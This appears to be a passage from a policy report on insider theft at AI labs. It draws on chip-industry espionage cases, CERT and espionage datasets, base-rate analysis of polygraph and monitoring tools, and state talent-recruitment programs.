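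Having so many specialists under one employer also made CXMT's job easier. Its recruits had all worked on the same process at the same company, so they could divide up the work of reproducing it at CXMT. Recruits from eight companies would each have known a different way of making memory. A recruiter would have the same advantage with an AI lab that employs a whole team on one training method.

Large firms caught thieves, but slowly. TSMC took nearly two years, and the Dutch companies took more than four. In the Samsung case, a court first sentenced Kim in February 2025, more than eight years after Park's notes were taken out of the building. Handwritten pages and photographs of a screen don't show up as copied files, so a lab that monitors only downloads would have missed much of this theft. TSMC had properly restricted access to its database, but a borrowed password was enough to get around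 the restriction.

Like the AI prosecutions, these cases don't show how many thefts small firms miss. Yvo Amar, a Dutch trade lawyer, told WorldECR that authorities hardly ever see such cases because they are so hard to trace, and that companies are increasingly reporting them. The main advantage of larger firms may be that they are better able to detect thefts.

The leading chip companies have mostly stayed ahead. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025, while most advanced Chinese production remained at around 7 nanometers. ASML still has no rival in EUV. Samsung lost more, since CXMT became a serious competitor in ordinary memory. Secrecy and China's limited access to equipment both protected these companies. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, and people close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters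 that export restrictions had slowed China for years. A stolen chip recipe is of limited use to a thief who lacks the machines. Similarly, a shortage of computing power can limit a thief's use of an AI lab's stolen methods, but it is much less of an obstacle to using stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

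## How often employees steal secrets, and why

The earlier calculations assumed that 0.05% of employees steal something each year. That rate was invented, because nobody has measured the real one. Researchers have collected cases in which the thief was caught, and survey firms have asked companies what went wrong. The cases are good evidence about who steals and why, but much weaker evidence about how often employees steal.

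### Thefts from companies

CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has gathered records of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 thefts of confidential business information that US prosecutors had taken to court. It reports that 56% of the thieves had technical jobs and nearly three-quarters had permission to use what they took. Three-quarters still worked for the company when they stole, but 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing business. More than half took something in the month before they left, compared with only 9% across all the insider crimes in CERT's files, which include fraud and sabotage.

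In 27 of the 48 cases, an employee acted mostly alone, usually to take something to a new job or a side business. These people often seemed to feel that the work was theirs. A third had shown signs of dissatisfaction, typically after the company refused them a raise, promotion or transfer. In the other 21, a leader recruited insiders for a larger plan, such as launching a rival product. Dissatisfaction appeared in only 10% of those cases.

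In just over half of the cases with a leader, the leader had access to only part of what he wanted and had to get the rest, mainly by recruiting colleagues. Compartmentalization did not prevent these thefts, but it made the thieves involve more people and plan for longer. All 21 cases produced some warning sign beforehand, though CERT's files would not include plots that went undetected.

*Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) examined 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries, excluding thefts of classified or export-controlled information. More than 70% of the thieves were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% in thefts that benefited a domestic organization. In 22 cases the beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth. A foreign organization clearly made the first approach and supplied money or technical help in only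 six cases. The employee made the offer in 11, and it is unclear who started the other 12.

A third CERT study, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013), estimates that about 70% of departing insiders' last thefts happen in their final 60 days of employment. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to 26 of the 93 cases on file, the only ones with exact dates and a thief who left before anyone noticed the theft. The curve fitted poorly by the study's own test, and the estimate leaves out thieves who stay in their jobs, as a spy might. Linwei Ding did leave Google, but his last charged upload came more than seven months before he resigned, outside the 60-day window.

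### Americans who spied

The US Defense Department's personnel-security research center keeps a database of Americans who spied. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) uses it to describe 209 people, relying on public sources. Most were convicted, but she also counted some who defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors when the evidence against them was clear. The database covers only US citizens, so it would exclude both Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan.

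The table gives the sole or main motive of the people who began spying in each period.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 3% | 1% |

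Loyalty has become a more common motive relative to money. Part of the change comes from how the center counts cases, because the most recent group includes more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. Having more than one motive has also become more common, rising from about a third of the earliest group to two-thirds of the most recent.

Coercion nearly disappeared as a motive for stealing secrets when Eastern European governments could no longer threaten relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain and exposing someone as gay became a weaker threat. Other governments may still threaten employees' families.

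Sixty percent of recent spies approached the foreign side themselves, and foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter. Among spies whose payments are known, 68% received nothing, often because the authorities stopped them before they could hand anything over.

The CERT thieves and the spies had somewhat different motives. The thieves mostly wanted a better position, such as a new job or a company of their own. For the spies, even wanting money could be partly about status. After interviewing three people who had spied for money, a psychiatrist cited by Herbig thought their deeper motive was fear of failure.

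### Prosecutions and surveys

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created the two federal crimes that prosecutors charged Ding with. Prosecutors brought only 11 cases under the act in its first five years. Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* covers the roughly 124 cases brought by 2012. The pace rose as the FBI put more resources into trade-secret cases, so the number of cases depends at least as much on enforcement as on theft.

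Prosecutors also make mistakes, and they make them more often with some groups than others. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, analyzed a random sample of 136 cases under the Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races, though it noted that some causes of the disparities might be benign. CERT's finding on countries of birth should therefore be treated with caution, because if investigators look harder at foreign-born engineers, those engineers will be overrepresented in case files.

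Surveys cover far more incidents. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), funded by the security vendor DTEX, counted 7,490 at 354 organizations in 2025. Most of these incidents were not theft. The survey's definition even includes outsiders who steal an employee's login, according to Ponemon's *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports that careless or mistaken insiders caused 13.8 incidents per organization and more than half of the cost. The survey covers only organizations that had at least one material incident in the past year, so it can't show how many companies had none.

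Ponemon Institute's figures on the frequency of insider incidents need to be read with care. Its *2020 Cost of Insider Threats* (2020), which ObserveIT and IBM sponsored, said that incidents had tripled since 2016 to 3.2 per organization. But the summary by Ponemon (2020) gives a total of 4,716 incidents at 204 organizations, or about 23 each. The same calculation gives 21 per organization in both the 2018 and 2025 studies, which suggests no growth.

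In a separate Ponemon survey for OPSWAT, another security company, 61% of organizations had file-related breaches caused by negligent or malicious insiders within two years, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*.

In the defense center's database, 74 people began spying in the 1980s and only 67 in the following 26 years, though investigators have probably not yet found all the recent ones. People in the security business often say that the problem is getting worse, and they may be right. *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology*, from INSA, an association for the intelligence and national security sector, described the campaign to steal American technology as accelerating. It also cited congressional testimony that the campaign will intensify, but testimony doesn't measure how often theft happens.

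### An estimate for a lab of 5,000

The table applies five rates to a lab of 5,000 people, a little smaller than Anthropic. Where a source gives a number of people but not the size of the population they came from, the table uses a rough assumption for that size.

| Source of the rate | Numerator and denominator | Expected cases a year at the lab | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act prosecutions | 124 in 16 years; assumes 150 million US workers | 0.0003 | 3,900 years |
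| Americans who began spying, 1990–2015 | 67 in 26 years; assumes 4 million people with security clearances | 0.003 | 310 years |
| Engineers charged at leading AI companies | 2 in 5 years; assumes an average of 15,000 technical staff | 0.13 | 7.5 years |
| Survey paid for by OPSWAT | 61% of organizations in two years, including negligence | 0.5 | 2 years |
| Survey paid for by DTEX | About 5 malicious incidents per organization a year | 5 | 10 weeks |

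The last row is an estimate. CFOtech reported about 25 incidents per organization in 2025, while the survey's totals give 21. Carelessness caused 13.8 of them, which leaves 7 to 11 caused by malicious insiders or stolen logins. Those two groups cost organizations almost the same total amount, so if their incidents were about equally expensive on average, malicious insiders caused four to six per organization. These include sabotage and fraud as well as theft.

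The highest estimate is almost 20,000 times the lowest, mainly because the sources count different things. The first row divides by every worker in the country, including cooks and bus drivers. If only 5 million workers handle secrets worth stealing, the estimate rises from one case in 3,900 years to one in 130. The second row has a similar weakness because some of the spies had no clearance. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a separate count by the same center, found 83 people who were arrested from late 1985 onward and convicted by the end of 2017 of taking Defense Department resources. That is also about 2.6 a year, but the two lists probably overlap.

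The row for AI companies is the most relevant but the least reliable. It depends on only two people, Ding and Alfozan, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a charge that isn't theft. Excluding him would halve the rate. The 15,000 figure is a guess, set below Zeki's 2026 count of 20,900 because the companies used to be smaller.

That row is best treated as a minimum, since it counts only people whom prosecutors charged. The 0.05% rate used earlier would mean 2.5 thefts a year at this lab, which fits the AI row if prosecutors charge about one thief in nineteen. Nobody knows the real share. If it is one in two, the lab has a theft about every four years, and if it is one in two hundred, the lab has one every two weeks. If a quarter of 2.5 thefts a year benefited a foreign company or government, as in CERT's 48 cases, that would be one such theft roughly every 19 months.

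### What is different at AI labs

Rivals constantly try to hire AI researchers, and most of the thieves in CERT's cases already had somewhere else to go when they stole. This suggests measuring risk per departure instead of per employee. If 10% of a lab's staff leave each year, an annual theft rate of 0.05% of staff equals 0.5% of leavers. At the same rate per leaver, a lab of the same size that loses 20% of its staff a year would have twice as many thefts.

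Past payments to spies suggest that cash would tempt few wealthy researchers. In the defense center's database, nobody who began spying after 1990 is known to have received as much as $1 million for it, and only three are known to have received $100,000 or more. But a foreign employer can offer more than a spy agency usually does, as CXMT did for one of the people it recruited from Samsung. Well-paid researchers can also feel envy, grievance and fear of failure. A researcher earning $1 million may feel passed over if a colleague gets an offer of $50 million.

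Unvested shares discourage people from leaving, which should delay thefts connected with a new job. They may also bunch departures around the dates when shares vest, or when a newly listed company first lets its staff sell. Those are sensible times for a lab to watch more closely for theft.

Researchers may also feel that a method belongs to them because they invented it. Nearly half of the thieves CERT studied had helped develop what they took, and 44% of all the thieves had signed an agreement that what they took belonged to the company.

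Strong views about AI safety are harder to fit into the existing data, because CERT's 48 cases are nearly all about business advantage. The nearest match is the group of leakers in Herbig's study, which includes Edward Snowden. An employee who believes a lab is hiding a danger may give documents to a journalist or a regulator, and the law protects some of these disclosures. Another may want to release a model's weights, thinking no company should control something so powerful. The same convictions could make employees less willing to help a careless rival or a hostile state, and no dataset shows which effect is larger.

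### What the data miss, and whether size matters

All the case collections include only thieves who were caught. CERT had no case in which a system administrator stole intellectual property, but the guidebook chapter published by InformIT warns that administrators may be stealing it undetected.

Quiet settlements are missing too. A company that finds its files on a former employee's laptop may prefer to get them back, have him sign a promise and avoid publicity. Even public disputes rarely become criminal cases. Prosecutors brought an average of about eight cases a year under the Act up to 2012. Even if they now brought thirty a year, there would have been about fifty federal trade-secret lawsuits filed in 2025 for every prosecution, although many lawsuits involve no employee theft or never prove any.

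None of these sources shows whether theft per employee rises or falls with firm size. The 2020 Ponemon study found that the cost of insider incidents varied with organization size, but cost is a poor measure of theft per employee, since a large firm has more employees who might steal and more systems to check afterwards.

Ponemon's sample includes only firms that had incidents, which would also distort any comparison by size. Suppose that 0.05% of employees steal each year at firms of every size. About 92% of firms with 5,000 staff would have at least one theft in a given year, so the survey would include nearly all of them and its estimate of their theft rate would be roughly right. Only about one in 40 firms with 50 staff would have a theft, and the survey would omit the other 39. At small firms, 2% of employees would seem to steal each year, 40 times the true rate, and concentration would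 look much safer than it is.

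## How well screening and monitoring find insiders

A lab can look for thieves on its staff by testing people, for example with lie detectors, or by monitoring what they do on its computers. Thieves are so rare that even a fairly accurate method of either kind will flag many more honest people than thieves.

Suppose 3 of a lab's 3,000 employees are stealing from it, and a test catches 80% of thieves but wrongly flags 1% of honest people. On average it will flag about two thieves and 30 innocent employees, so only about 7% of the people it flags are guilty. The test's accuracy is misleading because it leaves out the base rate, which is the share of people tested who are thieves. The base rate here, 1 in 1,000, is twice the hypothetical 0.05% used earlier. At 0.05%, only about 4% of those flagged would be guilty.

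The table shows what happens as the test makes fewer false positives, meaning innocent people or events that it flags.

| Honest employees wrongly flagged | Innocent people flagged | Thieves flagged | Share of those flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 2.4 | 2% |
| 1% | 30 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2.4 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 89% |

Catching more thieves helps much less. If the 1% test caught all three, the guilty share would rise only to 9%.

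Combining two such tests can work as well as using one far better test. If the lab investigates only people whom both tests flag, and the tests make unrelated mistakes, it will investigate on average 1.9 thieves and 0.3 innocent people, so 86% of those investigated are guilty. But each thief now has a 36% chance of escaping instead of 20%. Tests also often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag an innocent person who works at night and has just changed projects. If the second test also flags a fifth of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, the guilty share falls to 24%.

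How often the lab runs the test also matters. With a 1% error rate, the test flags 30 innocent people in a year if the lab tests everyone once, but up to 360 if it tests everyone monthly and flags different people each time.

Computer logs make the problem worse because they contain so many events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000 gives 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it gives 1,000 false alarms, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson believed a security officer would quickly learn to ignore such alarms. His site had a couple of dozen users and two break-ins a day, a much higher rate than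 a lab is likely to face from its own staff.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions and judges whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies, 1,606 people fail, including 8 spies. If they require stronger signs of lying to fail someone, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

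The example uses a higher accuracy than the research supports. The council used 57 studies to estimate how well polygraphs work, and all of them involved questions about specific incidents, usually mock crimes in a laboratory, where being caught had few consequences. Screening questions have to be vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and people may not know the right answer. An AI researcher who has changed jobs would probably find a question about a former employer's secrets even harder to answer.

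The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on them to screen employees. It thought the tests might still deter some people or prompt confessions if people believed they worked, but managers who believed this too might relax other precautions. Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a better test, and polygraph examiners don't have one.

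Federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, so they would become an option for AI labs mainly if the government took over the labs' security, as Aschenbrenner proposed. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, is a partial precedent. In 2006–2007, it cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

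Testing fewer people makes sense if they are the ones who could steal the most. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 employees in the council's example hold the sensitive jobs, and that half of the 10 spies are among them. Testing only those 1,000 at the looser threshold would catch 4 spies and flag about 160 loyal employees, whereas testing everyone would catch 8 spies and flag 1,598. Spies would still make up less than 3% of the people flagged, but that is about five times their share when everyone is tested. Compartmentalization therefore helps screening as well as secrecy, because it leaves a lab with fewer people to watch.

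### Planting thieves in company records

Monitoring tracks what people do, so it avoids the polygraph's problem of guessing what they feel. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded an unusually realistic trial, described in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013). The trial used records from a company of about 5,500 people, with roughly 1,000 computer actions per person each day. A separate team led by CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group, invented thefts based on real cases and added their traces to the records of real employees. The detection team learned who the culprits were only after it had produced its results. In the main scenario, three colleagues plotted over email and instant messages to steal company secrets and start a rival company.

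One detector looked for any unusual combination of behavior. Given a random day of planted activity and a random ordinary day, it rated the planted day as more suspicious 97% of the time. But with only 98 planted days among more than 100,000 others, most of the days it ranked highest were ordinary. Its top 5,000 included 72 of the planted days, and its top 50 included only 2. Another detector, designed to find someone leading a small group of thieves, put 9 planted days in its top 50 and 43 in its top 500. However, it never flagged a third of the planted days because they didn't fit its assumptions.

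Using several detectors together worked better. In the second month of the trial, four detectors ranked the six planted culprits very differently, but at least one member of each plot was among the top 31 names on one of the lists. An analyst who read the top 31 on all four lists, at most 124 people, would have had a starting point for each plot. Senator and colleagues still described the system as not ready for deployment. A later evaluation, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, tested it on 16 months of real records and reported that it could find a wide variety of planted scenarios without advance information about what they were or when they happened.

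Many other studies use CERT's artificial dataset, which makes detection look easier than it is. One version has 2,000 simulated employees, of whom 99 are malicious. That is about 5%, or 50 times the base rate in the 3,000-person lab. The same test would be right about 81% of the time when it flagged someone in this dataset, compared with about 7% in the lab. The simulated honest employees are also more predictable than real ones.

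*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that, on another version of the CERT data, waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm cut false positives from about 80 a day to 6. In the paper's own simulation, the stricter rule also took longer to confirm a thief, which is a serious drawback if the thief needs only one afternoon.

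### Google's system

Google has used a system called Facade to look for insiders since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system learns which colleagues usually open a document, database or internal website, then flags people who open it but have little connection with them. It learns from ordinary activity, so it doesn't need examples of past thefts. It assesses people by their role and coworkers rather than their own history, so it can handle new employees, which would be useful at a lab where most people have recently arrived.

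To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks posing as malicious insiders and looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some looked for unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. If analysts had checked the 10 people Facade ranked most suspicious each day, they would have found three or four of the 15. That would have taken at most 140 checks, or about 40 for each volunteer found. The estimate assumes that analysts would recognize a thief whenever they checked one.

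Those 10 checks a day cover about 0.01% of Google's workforce, a very low daily error rate for this kind of system. But the checks add up over a year, and real thieves are probably rarer than the volunteers were. Suppose 0.05% of 100,000 employees, or 50 people, steal each year, and the system finds the same share of them as it found of the volunteers. It would find about 12 thieves, and analysts would make 3,650 checks, about 300 for each thief found.

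Google's Facade system can't detect someone who steals files that are part of their normal work, and Google relies on other defenses for that. This is the system's main weakness, and it matters more for AI labs than its error rate. Most of the thieves in CERT's court cases had permission to use what they took. Linwei Ding's job gave him access to the kind of files he copied, which may be why Google didn't stop him for almost a year even though it had Facade. Facade is better suited to catching a product engineer who goes looking for model weights than a researcher who copies her own team's training method.

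It also doesn't work for AI agents, because it relies partly on information about people's managers and meetings. A lab whose staff increasingly work through agents would need another way to tell whether an agent's request for a file is normal.

### Language models as detectors

Language models can read messages and logs that older software could only count, so researchers have begun to test whether they can find insiders, with mixed results. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested two openly available models on logs from the CERT dataset. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious activity found with the share of alarms that are right, and is 100% only if both are perfect. When a model judged the raw logs without worked examples, its best F1 score was 31%. Results improved when one model first scored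 each stretch of activity on 17 signs of risk, such as copying files to a removable drive, and another then looked for patterns in the scores.

In that test, 46% of the stretches of activity were malicious. If a detector caught 90% of the malicious stretches and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, 88% of its alarms in that sample would be correct. If only one stretch in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't reflect real base rates. The harmless activity also came entirely from the 99 malicious employees, so the test can't measure how often the models would flag an innocent employee.

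In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) gave ten models 51 days of records from a simulated company. Before any planted insider started misbehaving, most of the models wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. A rate of one in 48 would mean flagging about 62 innocent people at a lab of 3,000. All ten models caught the disgruntled employee and the deliberate thief. But the thief had also tricked a colleague over the phone and taken over his account, and eight of the models treated that colleague as a suspect. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 identified him as a victim. The test covered one simulated company with very few insiders, so the rates are rough. Mistaking a victim for a suspect is still worrying for AI labs, because a foreign intelligence service may well work through the accounts of innocent researchers.

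There is less evidence from real companies. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, where some of the researchers work. Several language models vote on each log entry, and the paper reports that this cut the need for manual review by about 90%. This shows that the models save time, but not how many thieves they find, because manual review also falls when they wrongly dismiss an entry that a person would have questioned.

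### What a larger lab gains and loses

Merging labs doesn't change the ratio of false alarms to thieves caught if the test stays the same. Five labs of 600 people would together flag 30 innocent employees and 2.4 thieves a year, the same as one lab of 3,000. But the larger lab could employ full-time investigators. Each lab of 600 would have six false alarms a year and would catch a thief about once every two years, so its investigators would get little practice.

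A large lab also has more data about what is normal. Facade flags someone who opens a file that only another team uses. This method fails in a thirty-person startup where everyone opens everything, and in a large lab with open internal files, because unusual access is visible only when files are divided into compartments.

The drawback is that more people come under suspicion from a central team that doesn't know them. A manager in a small company can often explain an odd login in a minute, but in a company of 5,000, an analyst may open a file on the employee, question colleagues and suspend access in the meantime. The National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could cause agencies to lose skilled people, either because a false result cast suspicion on them or because they feared one. Monitoring could have the same effect, though none of these experiments measured resentment.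 If 3 of the 30 wrongly flagged employees resigned in anger, they would outnumber the thieves the lab caught, and they would take what they remembered to their next employer.

Labs can avoid much of this by looking for evidence that has few innocent explanations. The hidden recorder that OpenAI's staff found in a routine room check needed much less statistical interpretation than an engineer's late hours would.

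### Why nationality is a poor test

A security team that tries to reduce its alarms by looking only at employees from countries known for industrial espionage could miss many thieves. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 employees come from such countries and, as a deliberately strong assumption, are five times as likely to steal as everyone else. On average, 1.7 of the three thieves will be among those 600, and 1.3 will be among the other 2,400.

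| Whom the lab investigates | Innocent people | Thieves | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the 1% test flags | 30 | 2.4 | 7% |
| All 600 people from the country | 598 | 1.7 | 0.3% |
| All 600, if every thief came from there | 597 | 3 | 0.5% |
| People from the country whom the 1% test flags | 6 | 1.3 | 18% |

Nationality alone is a worse test than the polygraph in the council's example. Even if every thief came from that country, only one in 200 of the people investigated would be guilty, about the same share as among those the polygraph flags at its looser setting.

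Using nationality to decide whom to test catches about half as many thieves as testing everyone. The last row has the highest share of guilty people only because of the assumption that people from the country steal five times as often as their colleagues. If they steal at the same rate, the guilty share falls back to 7%, and the lab catches only about one thief in six.

The evidence that theft rates differ greatly by country of birth is weak. CERT found that most foreign beneficiaries of theft were in the thief's country of birth, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many people born in that country steal. Uneven investigation can also make equal rates look different. If two groups steal equally often, but investigators catch 60% of thieves in one and 20% in the other, the first group will appear to steal three times as often. A lab that then watches that group more closely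 will collect more cases that seem to confirm its suspicion. US prosecutors have brought wrongful cases against Chinese-born scientists.

Suspicion may also make other tests less reliable. The council cited evidence that truthful people can show the same polygraph responses as liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

Resignation helps identify thieves much better than nationality does. Suppose 300 people leave the lab in a year and two of the three thieves are among them, roughly the proportion in CERT's court cases. Applying the 1% test only to those 300 would flag, on average, 1.6 thieves and 3 innocent people, so about a third of those flagged would be guilty.

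A foreign intelligence service can get around a nationality screen by recruiting someone of a different nationality. A screen for foreign citizens would have flagged none of the spies in the US Defense Department's database.

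## State recruitment programs and pressure through families

Governments also recruit researchers openly, often through talent programs, and much of this recruiting involves no theft. Some governments can also pressure the researchers they recruit, because a researcher in San Francisco may have parents who live under that government or may travel on a passport it issued.

### What a talent program pays

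China has launched more than 200 talent programs, according to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research center. The best known is the Thousand Talents Program, which the Communist Party's General Office started in 2008. *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees* reports that the program offered recruits a living allowance of 1 million yuan (about $144,000) and at least 10 million yuan to set up a laboratory. Such programs also help with housing, children's schooling and jobs for spouses.

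China's human resources ministry counted 5,208 Thousand Talents recruits by 2015, according to Khang (2025), an analyst at the security firm Strider who testified to a US congressional commission. A later estimate is more than 8,000 by 2018, but the ministry stopped publishing totals around 2017, so that figure is harder to check.

China stopped promoting the program as US authorities investigated scientists who had joined it. Reuters reviewed more than 500 government documents and reported that a program called Qiming had become the main replacement (Taipei Times, 2023). The industry ministry oversees Qiming and keeps the names of its recruits private. Qiming typically offers housing subsidies and signing bonuses of up to $700,000, matching what China offered chip specialists. Most of the people it selects have a PhD and have studied at top US universities.

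Local governments also run recruitment programs. Zhejiang province's Kunpeng Plan aimed to attract 200 technology experts in five years, and the city of Wenzhou, in Zhejiang, was prepared to invest up to 200 million yuan (about $28 million) in each expert. That sum includes start-up funding and housing as well as a personal reward, so it is closer to an investment in a new company than to a salary.

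Many of the people who contact researchers are commercial headhunters. Reuters found more than a dozen Qiming advertisements on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu. On ResearchGate, a social network for academics, one firm asked for help recruiting 5,000 overseas researchers and promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. The city of Huzhou pays employers up to 1.5 million yuan when the program accepts their nominees. Because so many people earn commissions, a message from a recruiter is weak evidence that an intelligence service is interested in the recipient.

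The offers often fail to bring people to China. The city of Zhuji reported more than 200 applicants in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had moved to China. Reuters' sources said that chip experts abroad worried about the political environment and about programs that might suddenly lose support.

A proposed program may target AI researchers more directly. Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing that would seek 1,000 top scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in fields that include AI. Strider sells intelligence about such efforts to companies, which gives it a reason to emphasize them.

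A Qiming bonus would probably not tempt many people at a frontier lab. Even the largest typical bonus is worth less than two years of Abdulrahman Alfozan's salary at OpenAI, excluding his stock. The offer of their own laboratory might be more attractive.

### Where recruiting becomes theft

US officials told Reuters that poaching talent is legal in itself. University researchers can break the law by taking US government research money without disclosing their Chinese affiliations, sharing proprietary information or violating export controls. Since October 2022, US rules have also restricted citizens and permanent residents from supporting the development and production of advanced chips in China. Engineers at private AI labs usually have no government grants, so grant rules don't apply to them, and their employers have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law.

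| What the recruiter asks for | Likely legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Resign and take a full-time job abroad | Usually lawful, apart from restricted work such as advanced chips |
| Keep the American job and work part-time abroad | Can be illegal for grant-funded researchers who hide it; usually a breach of contract for company employees |
| Bring files or explain confidential methods | Trade-secret theft or economic espionage |
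| Stay in the job and secretly carry out a foreign official's requests | Acting as an unregistered foreign agent |

Part-time recruitment is the most troublesome arrangement for an employer. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that Thousand Talents often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their US posts while working in China, but Young Thousand Talents, its branch for younger scientists, required a full-time move.

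This difference matters a great deal in AI because methods go out of date so fast. Someone who moves abroad for good takes only what they know when they leave, while a person who keeps the American job can pass on each new method as the lab discovers it.

Dean Boyd, a spokesman for the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, told Reuters that for foreign rivals, hiring Western experts is often as good as acquiring the technology. For AI, that is probably true of algorithmic secrets but not of model weights.

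### Who accepts the offers

The best evidence on who accepts offers comes from a 2023 study in *Science* by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang. They compared scientists who joined Young Thousand Talents in its first four rounds, between 2011 and 2013, with 73 who turned down offers. Physics World's *Participants of China’s Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* gives the number of returnees as 339, while SCCEI's brief gives 399.

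| Before the move | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted ranked in about the top 15% of early-career researchers with Chinese surnames in the United States, but those who refused were stronger. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang works, reported that most recruits had been postdocs or research fellows. The program appealed most to people who could have led their own research but lacked the money.

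The second half of the study matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed abroad and had the same PhD institution, the same field and a comparable early record. After moving, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches and 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually marks the head of the research group. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 when Shi and his colleagues allowed for funding and team size.

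The study can't detect theft, and academic papers are a poor measure of work that companies keep secret. But more money and larger teams explain much of the returnees' extra output, so their success is not evidence that they took secrets with them. Scholars told Teng (2026), in *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, that China was also attracting researchers whom the government had not targeted, especially early in their careers.

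A senior researcher at a frontier lab, with high pay and a team, resembles the scientists who refused recruitment offers, while a junior researcher who can't get enough computing time to test her own idea resembles those who accepted. Large labs may have more people in her position than startups do, since only a few employees can set the direction of a lab of 5,000. But Silicon Valley investors could also fund her idea, and she wouldn't have to move to another country.

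### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

No court has found that a state directed the employee in the AI cases against Alfozan and Linwei Ding. In the Twitter case, however, an appeals court upheld a conviction for secretly working for a foreign government.

Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015, helping to look after its relationships with journalists and celebrities there. His Saudi contact was a close associate of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to the appeal court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog. Prosecutors said Abouammo gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on Twitter. The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reported that he received a watch worth $42,000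 and two transfers of $100,000 in return. A legal summary, *SCOTUS* (2026), gives the payments as $300,000.

A second Twitter employee, the Saudi citizen Ali Alzabarah, also allegedly passed on information. The FBI said he and Ahmad Abouammo used their jobs to access users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. A grand jury indicted both men and a third, Ahmed Almutairi, in November 2019 for acting as unregistered Saudi agents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

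By then Abouammo had moved to Seattle and started a social media consulting company. When FBI agents visited his home there in October 2018, he told them the payments were for consulting. While they waited in the house, he made up an invoice to support the story and emailed it to them, according to the case summary by the Federalist Society, a legal organization.

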